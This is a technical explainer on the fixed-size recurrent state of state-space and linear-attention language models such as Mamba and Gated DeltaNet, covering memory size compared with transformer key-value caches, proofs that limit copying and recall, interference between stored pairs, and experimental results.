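# Fixed-size recurrent state as a memory bottleneck in state-space language models

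## How transformers and state-space models store what they have read

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes by repeating this step and appending one token each time. To use information from page one of a document on page fifty, the model has to keep that information in its working memory.

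Transformers, the design behind most language models since 2017, keep a separate record for every token, so their memory grows with the text. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, fold each new token into a fixed-size block of numbers called the recurrent state, or just the state. The state is a bottleneck because nearly everything a recurrent layer carries forward from earlier text has to pass through it. Researchers want to know how much the state can hold and whether someone inspecting the model can read its contents.

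In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) treat the choice between transformers and state-space models as one about compression. Attention, the transformer's mechanism, "explicitly does not compress context at all", which makes it both effective and inefficient. A recurrent model is efficient to run, and its quality depends on how well its state compresses the text.

### Attention and the key-value cache

Transformers and state-space models share the same basic structure. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own. If layers did nothing else, no information could travel from one token to the next, so at least some layers have to mix information across positions.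 The two designs differ in how they do this mixing.

In a transformer the mixing happens through attention. From the residual stream at position $t$, an attention layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i$$

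The exponential and the division together make up the softmax. Because the exponential magnifies differences, a single well-matching key can take almost all the weight, and the layer's output is then very close to that token's value. In practice, a layer runs several smaller copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel.

Earlier keys and values do not change when a new token arrives, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache holds one key and one value per past token in each layer and head. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* that both the memory and the work needed for each new token grow in proportion to the length of the text.

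### The recurrence and the selection gate

A state-space layer has a recurrence where the transformer has a growing store. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, write it (up to a transpose) as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

and the layer's output at that token is

$$y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is an input that the layer computes from the current token's residual stream, $h_t$ is the state after that token, and $y_t$ is the output. The term $A_t h_{t-1}$ is the old state, usually shrunk a little, so $A_t$ sets how much of it the layer keeps. The layer then writes to the state by adding $B_t x_t$, where $B_t$ sets how much of the input goes into each entry. $C_t$ determines which combination of entries the layer reads into the output. Once the layer has computed $h_t$, the software overwrites $h_{t-1}$, which is no longer needed.

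Earlier state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, so a layer could not treat a filler token differently from one it would need later. Gu and Dao demonstrated this limitation with selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A plain network with fixed dynamics reached 18.3% accuracy. The same network with token-dependent dynamics reached 97.0%, and the full Mamba block reached 99.8%.

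Mamba makes the dynamics depend on the token mainly through one positive quantity, $\Delta_t$, the selection gate. In Mamba-2's version, the update with the gate written out is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

where $A$ is a negative number learned in training. The gate appears twice, which is the important part. When $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ is close to one and the write is close to nothing, so the state passes the token almost untouched. (Gu and Dao's example of a token worth skipping is "um".) When $\Delta_t$ is large, the old state shrinks towards zero and the new token goes in strongly. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe the same coupling: a larger gate value speeds up forgetting and raises the weight of the current token. In the simplest case, with one entry per channel, Gu and Dao prove that the update reduces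 to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with $g_t$ between zero and one. This is a weighted average, and any weight the new token gains comes out of the old state.

The coupling is looser in the full model because $B_t$ also depends on the token. A layer can therefore clear its state with a large $\Delta_t$ and still write very little. Writing strongly while keeping the old contents is harder, since it takes a small $\Delta_t$ and a $B_t$ large enough to compensate. Mamba-3 also lets $A$ vary with the token, though Lahoti and colleagues report that this made no difference to performance.

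Each later step multiplies a token's contribution to the state by the keep factor. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of the original contribution after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000, while a factor of 0.9999 leaves roughly 90% after 1,000. The model can therefore retain an item over a long text only if the gate stays very near zero for almost every token in between, at least in the part of the state that stores the item.

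Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also structure their states differently. Mamba-1 gives every channel (one coordinate of the layer's input) its own gate and 16 state entries, with a separate decay rate for each entry. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads of 64, applies a single decay factor to the whole head, and gives each channel 128 entries. Dao and Gu accepted the cruder decay because it let them use the matrix-multiplication hardware on modern chips, which made much larger states practical.

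### Linear attention, the forget gate and the delta rule

Linear attention starts from the transformer and ends up in nearly the same place. It drops the softmax. The output is then $\sum_i (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$, and because the query no longer sits inside an exponential with each key, it can move outside the sum. All the layer needs from the past is one matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

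The product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a matrix in which each entry of the key is multiplied by each entry of the value. The layer adds the matrices from all tokens into a single matrix $S_t$, whose size is fixed. ($S_t$ is a recurrent state like $h_t$, while $S$ without a subscript is the state size, the number of entries.) If the keys are orthogonal unit vectors, a query equal to an earlier key returns exactly the value stored with it. When keys overlap, the result also includes contributions from other values, an error called interference.

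Dao and Gu proved that Mamba-2 is linear attention with a decay on the old state, where $B$ acts as the key, $x$ as the value and $C$ as the query. Results about linear-attention models therefore often carry over to state-space models, and vice versa, although the surrounding layers differ.

Plain linear attention only ever adds. Nothing leaves the matrix, and its entries tend to grow as the text gets longer. Lindqvist and Orvieto set out two changes that most newer designs build on. The first is the forget gate:

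$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The layer computes $\alpha_t$, a number between zero and one, from the current token and shrinks the whole old state by it. The other change, the delta rule, is more targeted. With the terms regrouped to make it easier to follow, it is:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

The bracket contains the new value minus the value the state already returns for this key. The layer writes only that difference to the state, scaled by a token-dependent strength $\beta_t$.

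Suppose the state returns the number 3 for a key of unit length, and the text then pairs that key with 5. Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so the next lookup returns 8. A forget gate with $\alpha_t = 0.5$ halves everything already in the state before adding 5, so the lookup returns 6.5. The delta rule with $\beta_t = 1$ replaces the old value, so the lookup returns 5, and values stored under orthogonal keys don't change.

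The delta rule alone, though, cannot clear the whole state at once when the subject changes, as a forget gate can. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a forget gate. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does the same with a finer gate. SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, describes it as a delta rule with a separate gate for each channel, acting on a fixed-size state that each step overwrites in place.

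### What the state is not

The word "memory" can also mean a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that then stay fixed for every user and every text. In contrast, the state starts at zero for each new text (in the standard set-up) and changes with every token. Mamba's notation blurs this distinction slightly, because $A$ is a parameter, while $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are values that the layer computes from each token using its parameters.

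*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) distinguishes the residual stream, which is local to a token, from the recurrent state, which compresses the whole text so far. Each layer reads from its state and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. But a layer may hold information in its state for hundreds of tokens without reading it out, and someone who looks only at the residual stream can miss it during that time.

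The recurrent state's closest relative is the key-value cache. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts both in one class, information that a model stores as a by-product of its computation and that has no separate interface for reading or writing. It labels the cache short-term and the state long-term, even though the cache is the one with exact records. The reason given is that exact records take too many resources to keep as a text grows, whereas a compressed state can span a text of any length without needing more.

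| | What happens at each new token | Size in a model of about 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Nothing | About 2.7 billion numbers |
| Residual stream | The model computes a new one | 2,560 numbers per token |
| Key-value cache | New entries join the old ones | 163,840 numbers per token (Pythia 2.8B) |
| Recurrent state | New contents overwrite the old | 41.9 million numbers in total (Mamba-2 2.7B) |

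Mamba layers also store the inputs from the last four tokens for a short convolution, which blends each token's inputs with those of its immediate neighbours. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calls this store the convolutional state and largely ignores it as minor. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, it holds about 21,500 numbers per layer, about 3% of the size of the recurrent state.

### How many tokens a state is worth

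Mamba-2 2.7B and the transformer Pythia 2.8B are convenient to compare because they are nearly the same size and were both trained on 300 billion tokens of the same dataset. Wang and Reid list 64 layers for Mamba-2 and 32 for Pythia, all of width 2,560.

A Mamba-2 layer doubles the model's width internally to 5,120 channels and gives each channel 128 entries. Its state therefore holds 5,120 × 128 = 655,360 numbers, and all 64 layers together hold 41,943,040. Pythia stores a key and a value for each token in each of its 32 layers. Each key or value has 2,560 numbers across all heads, so one token adds 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers to the cache. After 256 tokens, at most a page of text, the transformer's cache is exactly as large as Mamba-2's entire recurrent state, which does not grow as the model reads more.

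Mamba-1 2.8B has the same depth and width but only 16 entries per channel, so its whole state is 5.2 million numbers and the break-even point falls to 32 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the length both Pythia and Mamba-1 were trained on, Pythia's cache is 8 times the size of Mamba-2's state and 64 times the size of Mamba-1's.

According to *Stuffed Mamba*, a Mamba-2 layer's state is the same size as one attention layer's cache for 128 tokens, and a Mamba-2 model has about twice as many layers as a transformer of similar size has attention layers. The model's total state is therefore about the size of the transformer's cache for 256 tokens. Making both models wider doesn't change this figure, because the state and the cache grow by the same factor. Only more state entries per channel, or more recurrent layers relative to attention layers, would raise it.

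A model with fewer parameters can have more state entries in total if it has more layers. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gives configurations for two larger models built only from Mamba-2 layers. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model has 56 layers, which works out to 58.7 million state entries. Mistral's Codestral-Mamba has 7.3 billion parameters but 64 layers of the same width, which works out to 67.1 million.

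The 256-token figure makes Mamba-2's state look small partly because Pythia's cache is unusually large by current standards. Many newer transformers, and the attention layers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. If four query heads shared each set, Pythia's cache would be a quarter of the size and the break-even point would move to 1,024 tokens. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the cache further. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), the MLA layers in Moonshot's Kimi-VL store a single vector of 576 numbers per token, where a Pythia layer stores 5,120. The cache of 32 such MLA layers would match the size of Mamba-2's state at roughly 2,280 tokens.

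These comparisons count stored numbers, which is only a rough guide to content, because a model can retrieve much more from one store than from another of the same size. The trend in size is still clear, since the cache grows with the text while the state stays fixed. At a million tokens, even an MLA cache of that kind would be more than 400 times the size of the state.

### Recurrent layers in current models

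Few developers now use only one kind of memory. In 2024, Dao and Gu found that a 48-layer Mamba-2 model predicted text better when they replaced some of its layers with attention. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.60 with no attention layers to 8.26 with six, while a comparable transformer scored 8.68. They guessed that the attention layers look up particular earlier tokens, so the state doesn't have to hold everything.

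Most large models with recurrent layers in 2026 are hybrids of this sort, so they keep both a state and a key-value cache. NVIDIA's model card, *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026), describes a mixture of Mamba and transformer layers with 30 billion parameters and a context of up to a million tokens, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same approach at 550 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 use Gated DeltaNet. The largest example is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of MLA. Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes only the attention layers, according to Raschka in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The K3 launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), notes that recurrent layers complicate prompt caching.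 When two prompts begin with the same text, serving software normally reuses the cached keys and values for that text. A recurrent state has no separate entries that can be cut off where the shared text ends, so the software must have saved a copy of the state at that point. Moonshot had to contribute new code for this to vLLM, a widely used serving library.

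## The copying test and the limit on what a fixed state can hold

Capacity in bits is a more exact measure of what a state can hold than its number of entries. If a state can take $N$ distinct values, its capacity is $\log_2 N$ bits. A state with $S$ entries of 16 bits each can take at most $2^{16S}$ values, so its capacity is at most $16S$ bits.

Copying directly tests how much a fixed-size state can hold, because a model can reliably repeat a random string only if it has kept all of it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on the length of string that a model with a fixed-size state can copy. They also proved that a small transformer can copy far longer strings, and they ran experiments on both kinds of model.

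### The counting argument

The proof covers a very broad class, which Jelassi and colleagues call generalized state-space models. Such a model has a finite set of states, a starting state $s_0$ and two rules:

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = r(s_t)$$

The update rule $u$ turns the old state and the new token into the next state, and the output rule $r$ turns a state into an output token. Both can be any function, with no limit on parameters or computing time. Mamba, linear attention and older recurrent networks such as the LSTM all fit this description. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) points out that transformers also fit if every attention layer looks back over only a fixed number of tokens. Ordinary transformers and hybrid models do not fit, because their key-value caches grow.

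In the copying task, the model reads $n$ tokens, each picked at random from $D$ symbols, and then a marker that means "copy". It has to write out the same $n$ tokens, and any wrong token counts as a failure.

After the marker, the original string is no longer part of the model's input. The first output token depends only on the state at the marker. That token becomes the next input, so the next state and output also depend only on that earlier state. The same is true of every later token, so the state at the marker determines the entire copy.

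Now suppose that two different strings lead to the same state at the marker. The model writes the same thing in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Each state can produce a correct copy of at most one string. There are $D^n$ equally likely strings and only $N$ states, which gives

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{N}{D^n}$$

To succeed at least half the time, a model needs $N \ge D^n/2$, or a capacity of at least $n \log_2 D - 1$ bits.

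For example, there are eight strings of three letters that use only *a* and *b*. A model with four states (two bits) can copy at most four of them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Each extra letter doubles the number of strings and halves the best possible accuracy, which falls to 0.4% at ten letters. Better training cannot raise this limit, because it holds whatever rules the model learns.

A deep model has a separate state in each layer, and the limit applies to all of them combined. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that a stack of recurrent layers behaves like a single layer whose number of possible states is at most the product of the numbers for the individual layers. The stack's capacity in bits is therefore at most the sum of the layers' capacities.

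### How a small transformer copies long strings

A transformer can copy a string without compressing it, by looking up its place in the original. Suppose the string is *kqzvbtm* and the model has written *kqz* so far. It takes the last two letters it wrote, *qz*, finds them in the original, and writes the letter that follows them, *v*. Then it looks up *zv* and writes *b*. A run of consecutive tokens like *qz* is called an n-gram, so this procedure is called n-gram lookup.

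Jelassi and colleagues built a transformer with two layers that does this. The heads in the first layer average the tokens in windows of different lengths. Three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, is exactly the token two places back. By taking differences like this, the layer can assemble the last few tokens at every position. It stores the run before each token as that token's key and the token itself as the value, and uses the latest run as the query. In the second layer, the softmax puts almost all its weight on the position whose key matches the query, and the output is the token stored there. (For the first few tokens of the copy there is no full run to look up yet, so the model goes by distance from the marker instead.)

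The lookup can go wrong only if the same run occurs twice in the original. For a random string of length $n$, a vocabulary of $D$ tokens and runs of $g$ tokens, the probability of a repeat is below $n^2/D^g$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and runs of three tokens, that probability is below 0.01% for a string of 100,000 tokens. The width the transformer needs is proportional to $g$, which has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

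The transformer's cache still takes more memory as the string gets longer. Jelassi and colleagues note that this growth is close to the minimum, since the counting argument shows that a model with bounded memory needs about $n \log_2 D$ bits of it to copy $n$ random tokens. Transformers also have a counting limit. The 2026 paper *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* proves that the length of output a prompt can reliably elicit grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This limit rises with longer prompts, unlike the limit for a fixed state.

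### Experiments with trained models

A proof that a transformer can copy doesn't show that it will learn to, so Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM of about 40 million, to copy strings of random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. For strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about ten times as many.

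They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and a version with windowed heads like those in the construction stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. That version also seemed to have learned n-gram lookup. When the researchers planted a repeated run of up to four letters, its accuracy barely changed, but it began to drop with repeats of five or more.

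One experiment changed only the order of the input. The model was given a string and a short run of letters from it, and had to produce the letters that followed that run. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, but kept a perfect score on longer strings when the run came first. With the run first, the model can search for it while reading the string and ignore everything else. Mamba therefore had trouble because it had to store the whole string for a later question, not because the input was long.

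Jelassi and colleagues also tested pretrained Pythia transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba models of similar sizes trained on the same dataset. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. In the copying test, the prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. Even the smallest Pythia did much better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words hurt Mamba more than Pythia, and the largest Mamba scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens. The researchers attribute this to shuffled text being harder to compress than ordinary text. But ordinary word order also makes it easier to guess a word that the state has lost, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

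In the phone-book test, the prompt listed names with ten-digit phone numbers, and the model had to return a requested number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, which has about seven times as many parameters. On questions about a paragraph of text, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well when the paragraph was short, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraph got longer. The paragraph test used only 50 questions, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

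These Mamba models were all Mamba-1, and the pretrained ones had only an eighth as many state entries per channel as Mamba-2. The results are best read as evidence of what early state-space models could do in 2024.

### How tight the limit is

It would be natural to conclude that Mamba failed because its state was full. The numbers don't support this.

The whole state of the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters has 41.9 million entries. At 16 bits per entry, its capacity is about 671 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the counting argument limits the state to about 43 million random tokens. A million random tokens would take up only 2.3% of the capacity.

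Ordinary text needs even less room because much of it is predictable. Dao and Gu's attention-free Mamba-2 has a perplexity of 8.6, so it could in principle encode text at about 3.1 bits per token. At that rate, the same state could hold over 200 million tokens.

The models that failed in the 2024 experiments were nowhere near their limits either:

| Model and task | Bits the task requires | Capacity of the state at 16 bits per entry |
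|---|---|---|
| Mamba trained to copy, 300 random letters | About 1,400 | About 25 million |
| Pretrained Mamba-1 2.8B, phone book with 70 entries | About 2,300 for the numbers, plus the names | About 84 million |

The trained Mamba model needed 100 times as many examples as a transformer to learn to copy a 300-letter string, even though its state had room for nearly 18,000 such strings. This capacity figure assumes that the model doubled its width internally, as Mamba normally does.

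Jelassi and colleagues point out that even 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store 2,000 tokens, and that a model with enough room may still not learn to use it. They attribute the gap between the pretrained models to the architecture, which makes copying easier for a transformer. So the theorem guarantees that every fixed-size state fails at some length, but it doesn't explain why a particular model fails at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

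Part of the explanation is that the theorem allows any update rule and any output rule, while real layers are far more restricted. An ideal model could use all 65,536 values of a 16-bit entry. A Mamba layer can only shrink its old state, add something to it and read out weighted sums. Rounding at each step gradually erases the finest digits of an entry, and interference from other items can obscure more of them. The practical capacity is therefore much lower than the bit count. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that single linear-attention layers trained only to copy stored about one random 12-bit token per 30 entries, or 0.4 bits per entry. Even at that rate, the state has room for thousands of tokens, and a DeltaNet language model copied 4,096-token passages with 99.8% accuracy after they fine-tuned it for copying.

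### Chain of thought, search tools and attention

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought. A recurrent model that does this is still limited by its fixed-size state, because it can only write down information that is still in the state, and it reads what it wrote back through the same state.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that chain of thought does not remove the limit. If a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the text, then for long enough texts it fails at basic retrieval tasks, however many steps it writes. These include returning the token at a given position and returning the token that followed a given one. The proof uses a thought experiment with two people, because the answer is a single token and counting possible outputs, as in the copying proof, doesn't work.

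One person runs the model over the text and hands the final state to the other, who has not seen the text. The second person asks the model which token was at position 1 and lets it reason for as long as it needs. They repeat this from the saved state for every other position. If the model always answers correctly, the second person can reconstruct the entire text from the state, so the state must be large enough to hold all of it. The reasoning cannot add information about the text because it happens after the handover.

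The same limit applies to some tasks that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. Wen and colleagues use a graph with two hubs, where every other node connects to one of the hubs at random. A final edge then joins two of these nodes. If they belong to different hubs, the edge links the two halves into a tree, and if they share a hub, it creates a loop. A model that reads this edge last must have remembered which hub each node belongs to.

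Chain of thought can't bring back text that the state has lost, but it does help recurrent models with other problems. Wen and colleagues proved that, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, it lets a recurrent model of constant size solve some problems it could not solve otherwise.

Giving the model another way to reach the earlier text does remove the limit. Wen and colleagues considered a tool that searches this text for a pattern (a regular expression). With this tool and chain of thought, even a simple recurrent model can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The model writes its working into the text and searches for the latest entry whenever it needs one. A tool that only returns the token after a given token isn't enough, because if every second token in a text is the same filler, looking up any other token returns the filler.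 Adding one attention layer at the end of the model works as well as the search tool, which gives a theoretical reason for building hybrids.

Malach and colleagues extended the negative result to any task in which the number of likely answers keeps growing, such as adding longer and longer numbers. They proved that a single tool call doesn't help with these tasks, since the result still has to pass through the state before the model can write a long answer. Repeated calls do help, as they showed by giving Mamba a pointer that it could move along the text one token at a time. After training on sums of numbers with up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while a transformer trained the same way failed on numbers longer than those in its training data.

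Their coding experiment was closer to practical use. They fine-tuned a Mamba and a Pythia model, each with 1.4 billion parameters, to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. Mamba did better than Pythia on larger programs when it was trained to work in rounds, running the code and changing a few files at a time. It failed on those programs when it was trained to print every file first and then write all the changes.

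Hybrids can also work with little memory of either kind. In the constructions by Cooper and colleagues, recurrent layers scan a long text and extract a short instruction about where to look, and attention over a limited stretch of text then retrieves the right token. In their experiments on selective copying and a form of associative recall, hybrids matched or beat pure models that had six times as many parameters.

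Wen and colleagues' experiments fit the direction of their theory. They trained small models to recognise trees with 16, 32 or 64 nodes. With chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, while transformers did better throughout. With search, every model was close to perfect. The experiments don't test the limit itself, because a tree with 64 nodes has only 63 edges, which take at most 756 bits to write down, and 48 numbers of 16 bits could hold that.

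They also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. They used 350 questions that every model answered correctly when given only those two paragraphs. When they mixed in as many as six irrelevant paragraphs in random order, the Mamba model lost the most accuracy, and a hybrid with four attention layers lost much less. When the two relevant paragraphs came last, every model's accuracy stayed stable. Both versions had the same amount of text, so the difficulty came from finding and keeping the relevant part.

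### Counting entries instead of bits

These limits are all measured in bits, so they show how many entries a state needs only if each entry has finite precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could store an entire book in its digits. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, found a limit on the number of entries that holds even with unlimited precision.

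Their task repeatedly presents $R$ different keys in shuffled order, each time with a fresh random vector. When a key returns, the model has to predict a noisy number that depends on the vector that came with that key last time, so it must keep the vectors for different keys separate. The regret is the total amount by which the model's squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. If the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, the model's error never converges to the best predictor's.

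For the recurrent models they studied, the regret grows this way unless the total number of state entries grows at least about as fast as $R/\log R$. They constructed a recurrent model that succeeds with a number of entries proportional to $R$, so the bound is nearly tight. Softmax attention needs a width of only about $\log R$, because the cache already stores the vectors separately and the model only has to distinguish the keys. At fixed depth, attention without the softmax fails at any width, which suggests that sharp selection matters as well as capacity.

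A bound like this can hold with unlimited precision only because it restricts what the model can do. The gates have a simple form, and the layers can't encode a book in the digits of one number and then decode it. These restrictions also narrow the result's scope, since the proof allows token-dependent gates only in the first layer, whereas Mamba has them in every layer. The bound also leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used to calculate a number of keys for a particular model.

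Arda and colleagues therefore trained ordinary two-layer transformers and Mamba-2 models, including Mamba-2's gates, on a related task with 8 to 128 keys. They looked for the smallest width at which a model closed 80% of the gap between ignoring the history and predicting as well as possible. For transformers, this width stayed between 10 and 24. For Mamba-2, it rose steeply with the number of keys, and in some cases no width they tried was enough.

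The result reversed when the relevant item was always a fixed number of steps back and the model mainly had to maintain a running estimate. On that task, a transformer needed 5.2 times as much memory as Mamba-2 to pass the same 80% mark.

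## Associative recall and how pairs are stored on top of one another

Copying requires a model to keep everything it has read, but predicting ordinary text more often requires recalling one earlier item from a cue. If a novel introduces an Inspector Halloran on page one, a model that reads "Inspector" on page fifty should predict "Halloran". Researchers use the term associative recall for this task, in which the model has to return the value that came with a given key earlier in the text.

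In the synthetic version of the test, the text lists random pairs and then repeats some of the keys:

A 4 B 3 C 6 B ? A ?

The right answers are 3 and 4. A text with several queries, like this one, is an instance of multi-query associative recall (MQAR). For every token that has occurred before, the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. The pairs are random and change with every text, so the answers have to come from the recurrent state or the key-value cache rather than the parameters.

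In a recurrent state, all the pairs share the same entries, so a query has to pull one pair back out of a sum.

### Interference by hand

A two-entry state is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a text pairs the key (1, 0) with the value 5, and then the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 10. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap.

Plain linear attention multiplies each key by its value and adds the results:

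$$5 \cdot (1, 0) + 10 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)$$

A lookup takes the dot product of this state with the query. Querying with the first key returns 11 instead of 5 because the second pair adds interference of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Querying with the second key returns 13 instead of 10 because the first pair adds interference of 0.6 × 5 = 3.

The delta rule at full strength does better. After the first pair the state is (5, 0), which returns 3 for the second key. The rule writes only the missing 7:

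$$(5, 0) + 7 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (9.2, 5.6)$$

The second key now returns exactly 10, but the first returns 9.2, so the error has moved to the older pair. *Q-Delta* (2026) describes the delta rule as changing the state along the direction of the current key. This also changes the value returned for any older key that overlaps with that direction, here by 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.

The state could have stored both pairs, since a state of (5, 8.75) returns 5 for the first key and 10 for the second. The delta rule would approach that state if the text kept repeating the two pairs, because each repetition cuts the error to 36% of its previous size. But most texts state a fact only once or twice.

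Real layers use keys with more coordinates, which overlap less. Two random keys of length one have a dot product of around 0.25 (ignoring the sign) if they have 16 coordinates, and around 0.09 if they have 128. Each overlap is small, but a lookup adds one for every other pair in the state. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of pairs.

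### Recall and the gap in predicting text

In 2023, some of the main alternatives to the transformer were gated convolutions such as H3, Hyena and the early versions of RWKV. They mix information across positions with filters that stay the same for every text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data and found that the gated convolutions predicted text somewhat worse than transformers. They then looked for the tokens that accounted for the difference.

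"Zoology: Measuring and Improving Recall in Efficient Language Models" counts a token as predictable by recall if it completes a two-token sequence that appeared earlier in the same text and at most 1,250 times in the training data. (A model may simply have memorised more common sequences.) These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted, on average, for 82% of the perplexity gap between gated-convolution models, such as Hyena, and transformers. On these tokens, a Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.00, against 2.16 for a transformer with 125 million. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better, at 12.28 against 12.45. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on the recall tokens than a transformer with 70 million.

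This was surprising because gated convolutions had already passed tests of associative recall. Those tests used a single query, always at the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues designed MQAR to be closer to real text, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and several queries at varying positions. A two-layer transformer of width 64 solved it at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the length of the text.

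They also tested whether better recall would close the gap in ordinary text. They added attention to three layers of a gated-convolution model with about 350 million parameters, but only at tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. With the same kind of attention at random positions instead, it was 6.17. This is good evidence that weak recall caused most of the gap for these models.

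Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) followed up *Zoology*, which didn't test Mamba, with *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They compared six designs, including Mamba, on MQAR while varying how much memory each could use. They trained the models on texts with up to 64 pairs and tested them on longer texts with up to 256. Within each design, a larger state almost always improved recall. Designs with the same state size still differed a great deal in recall, and Mamba made the best use of a small state among the existing designs. The paper also proves that any recurrent model needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the text to solve MQAR, which is the same kind of limit as for copying.

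Its comparison of language models with about 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, includes these results:

| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity on other tokens | 8.10 | 8.29 |
| Accuracy at finding information in documents (FDA test) | 73.2% | 12.9% |
| Average accuracy on common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.8% |

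The 82% from *Zoology* doesn't apply to Mamba. The same formula gives roughly 30% for these figures, so most of Mamba's small deficit in predicting text came from tokens that this rule doesn't classify as recall. But Mamba failed to find most of the information in the document test despite predicting text almost as well as the transformer, which shows that average perplexity is a poor measure of recall. The common-sense questions come with very little text, so they barely test recall.

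The 2024 paper's own design, Based, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. Linear attention alone performed poorly on MQAR, and Arora and colleagues guessed that it lacked the precision to compare neighbouring tokens. Mamba instead handles neighbouring tokens with a short convolution, which turned out to be central to how it performs recall.

### How much of the gap came from training

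*Zoology* tried four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, for each model on MQAR. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated the comparison with a much finer search in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, a project of more than 3,000 training runs. Transformers learned the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and close to perfect in a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss.

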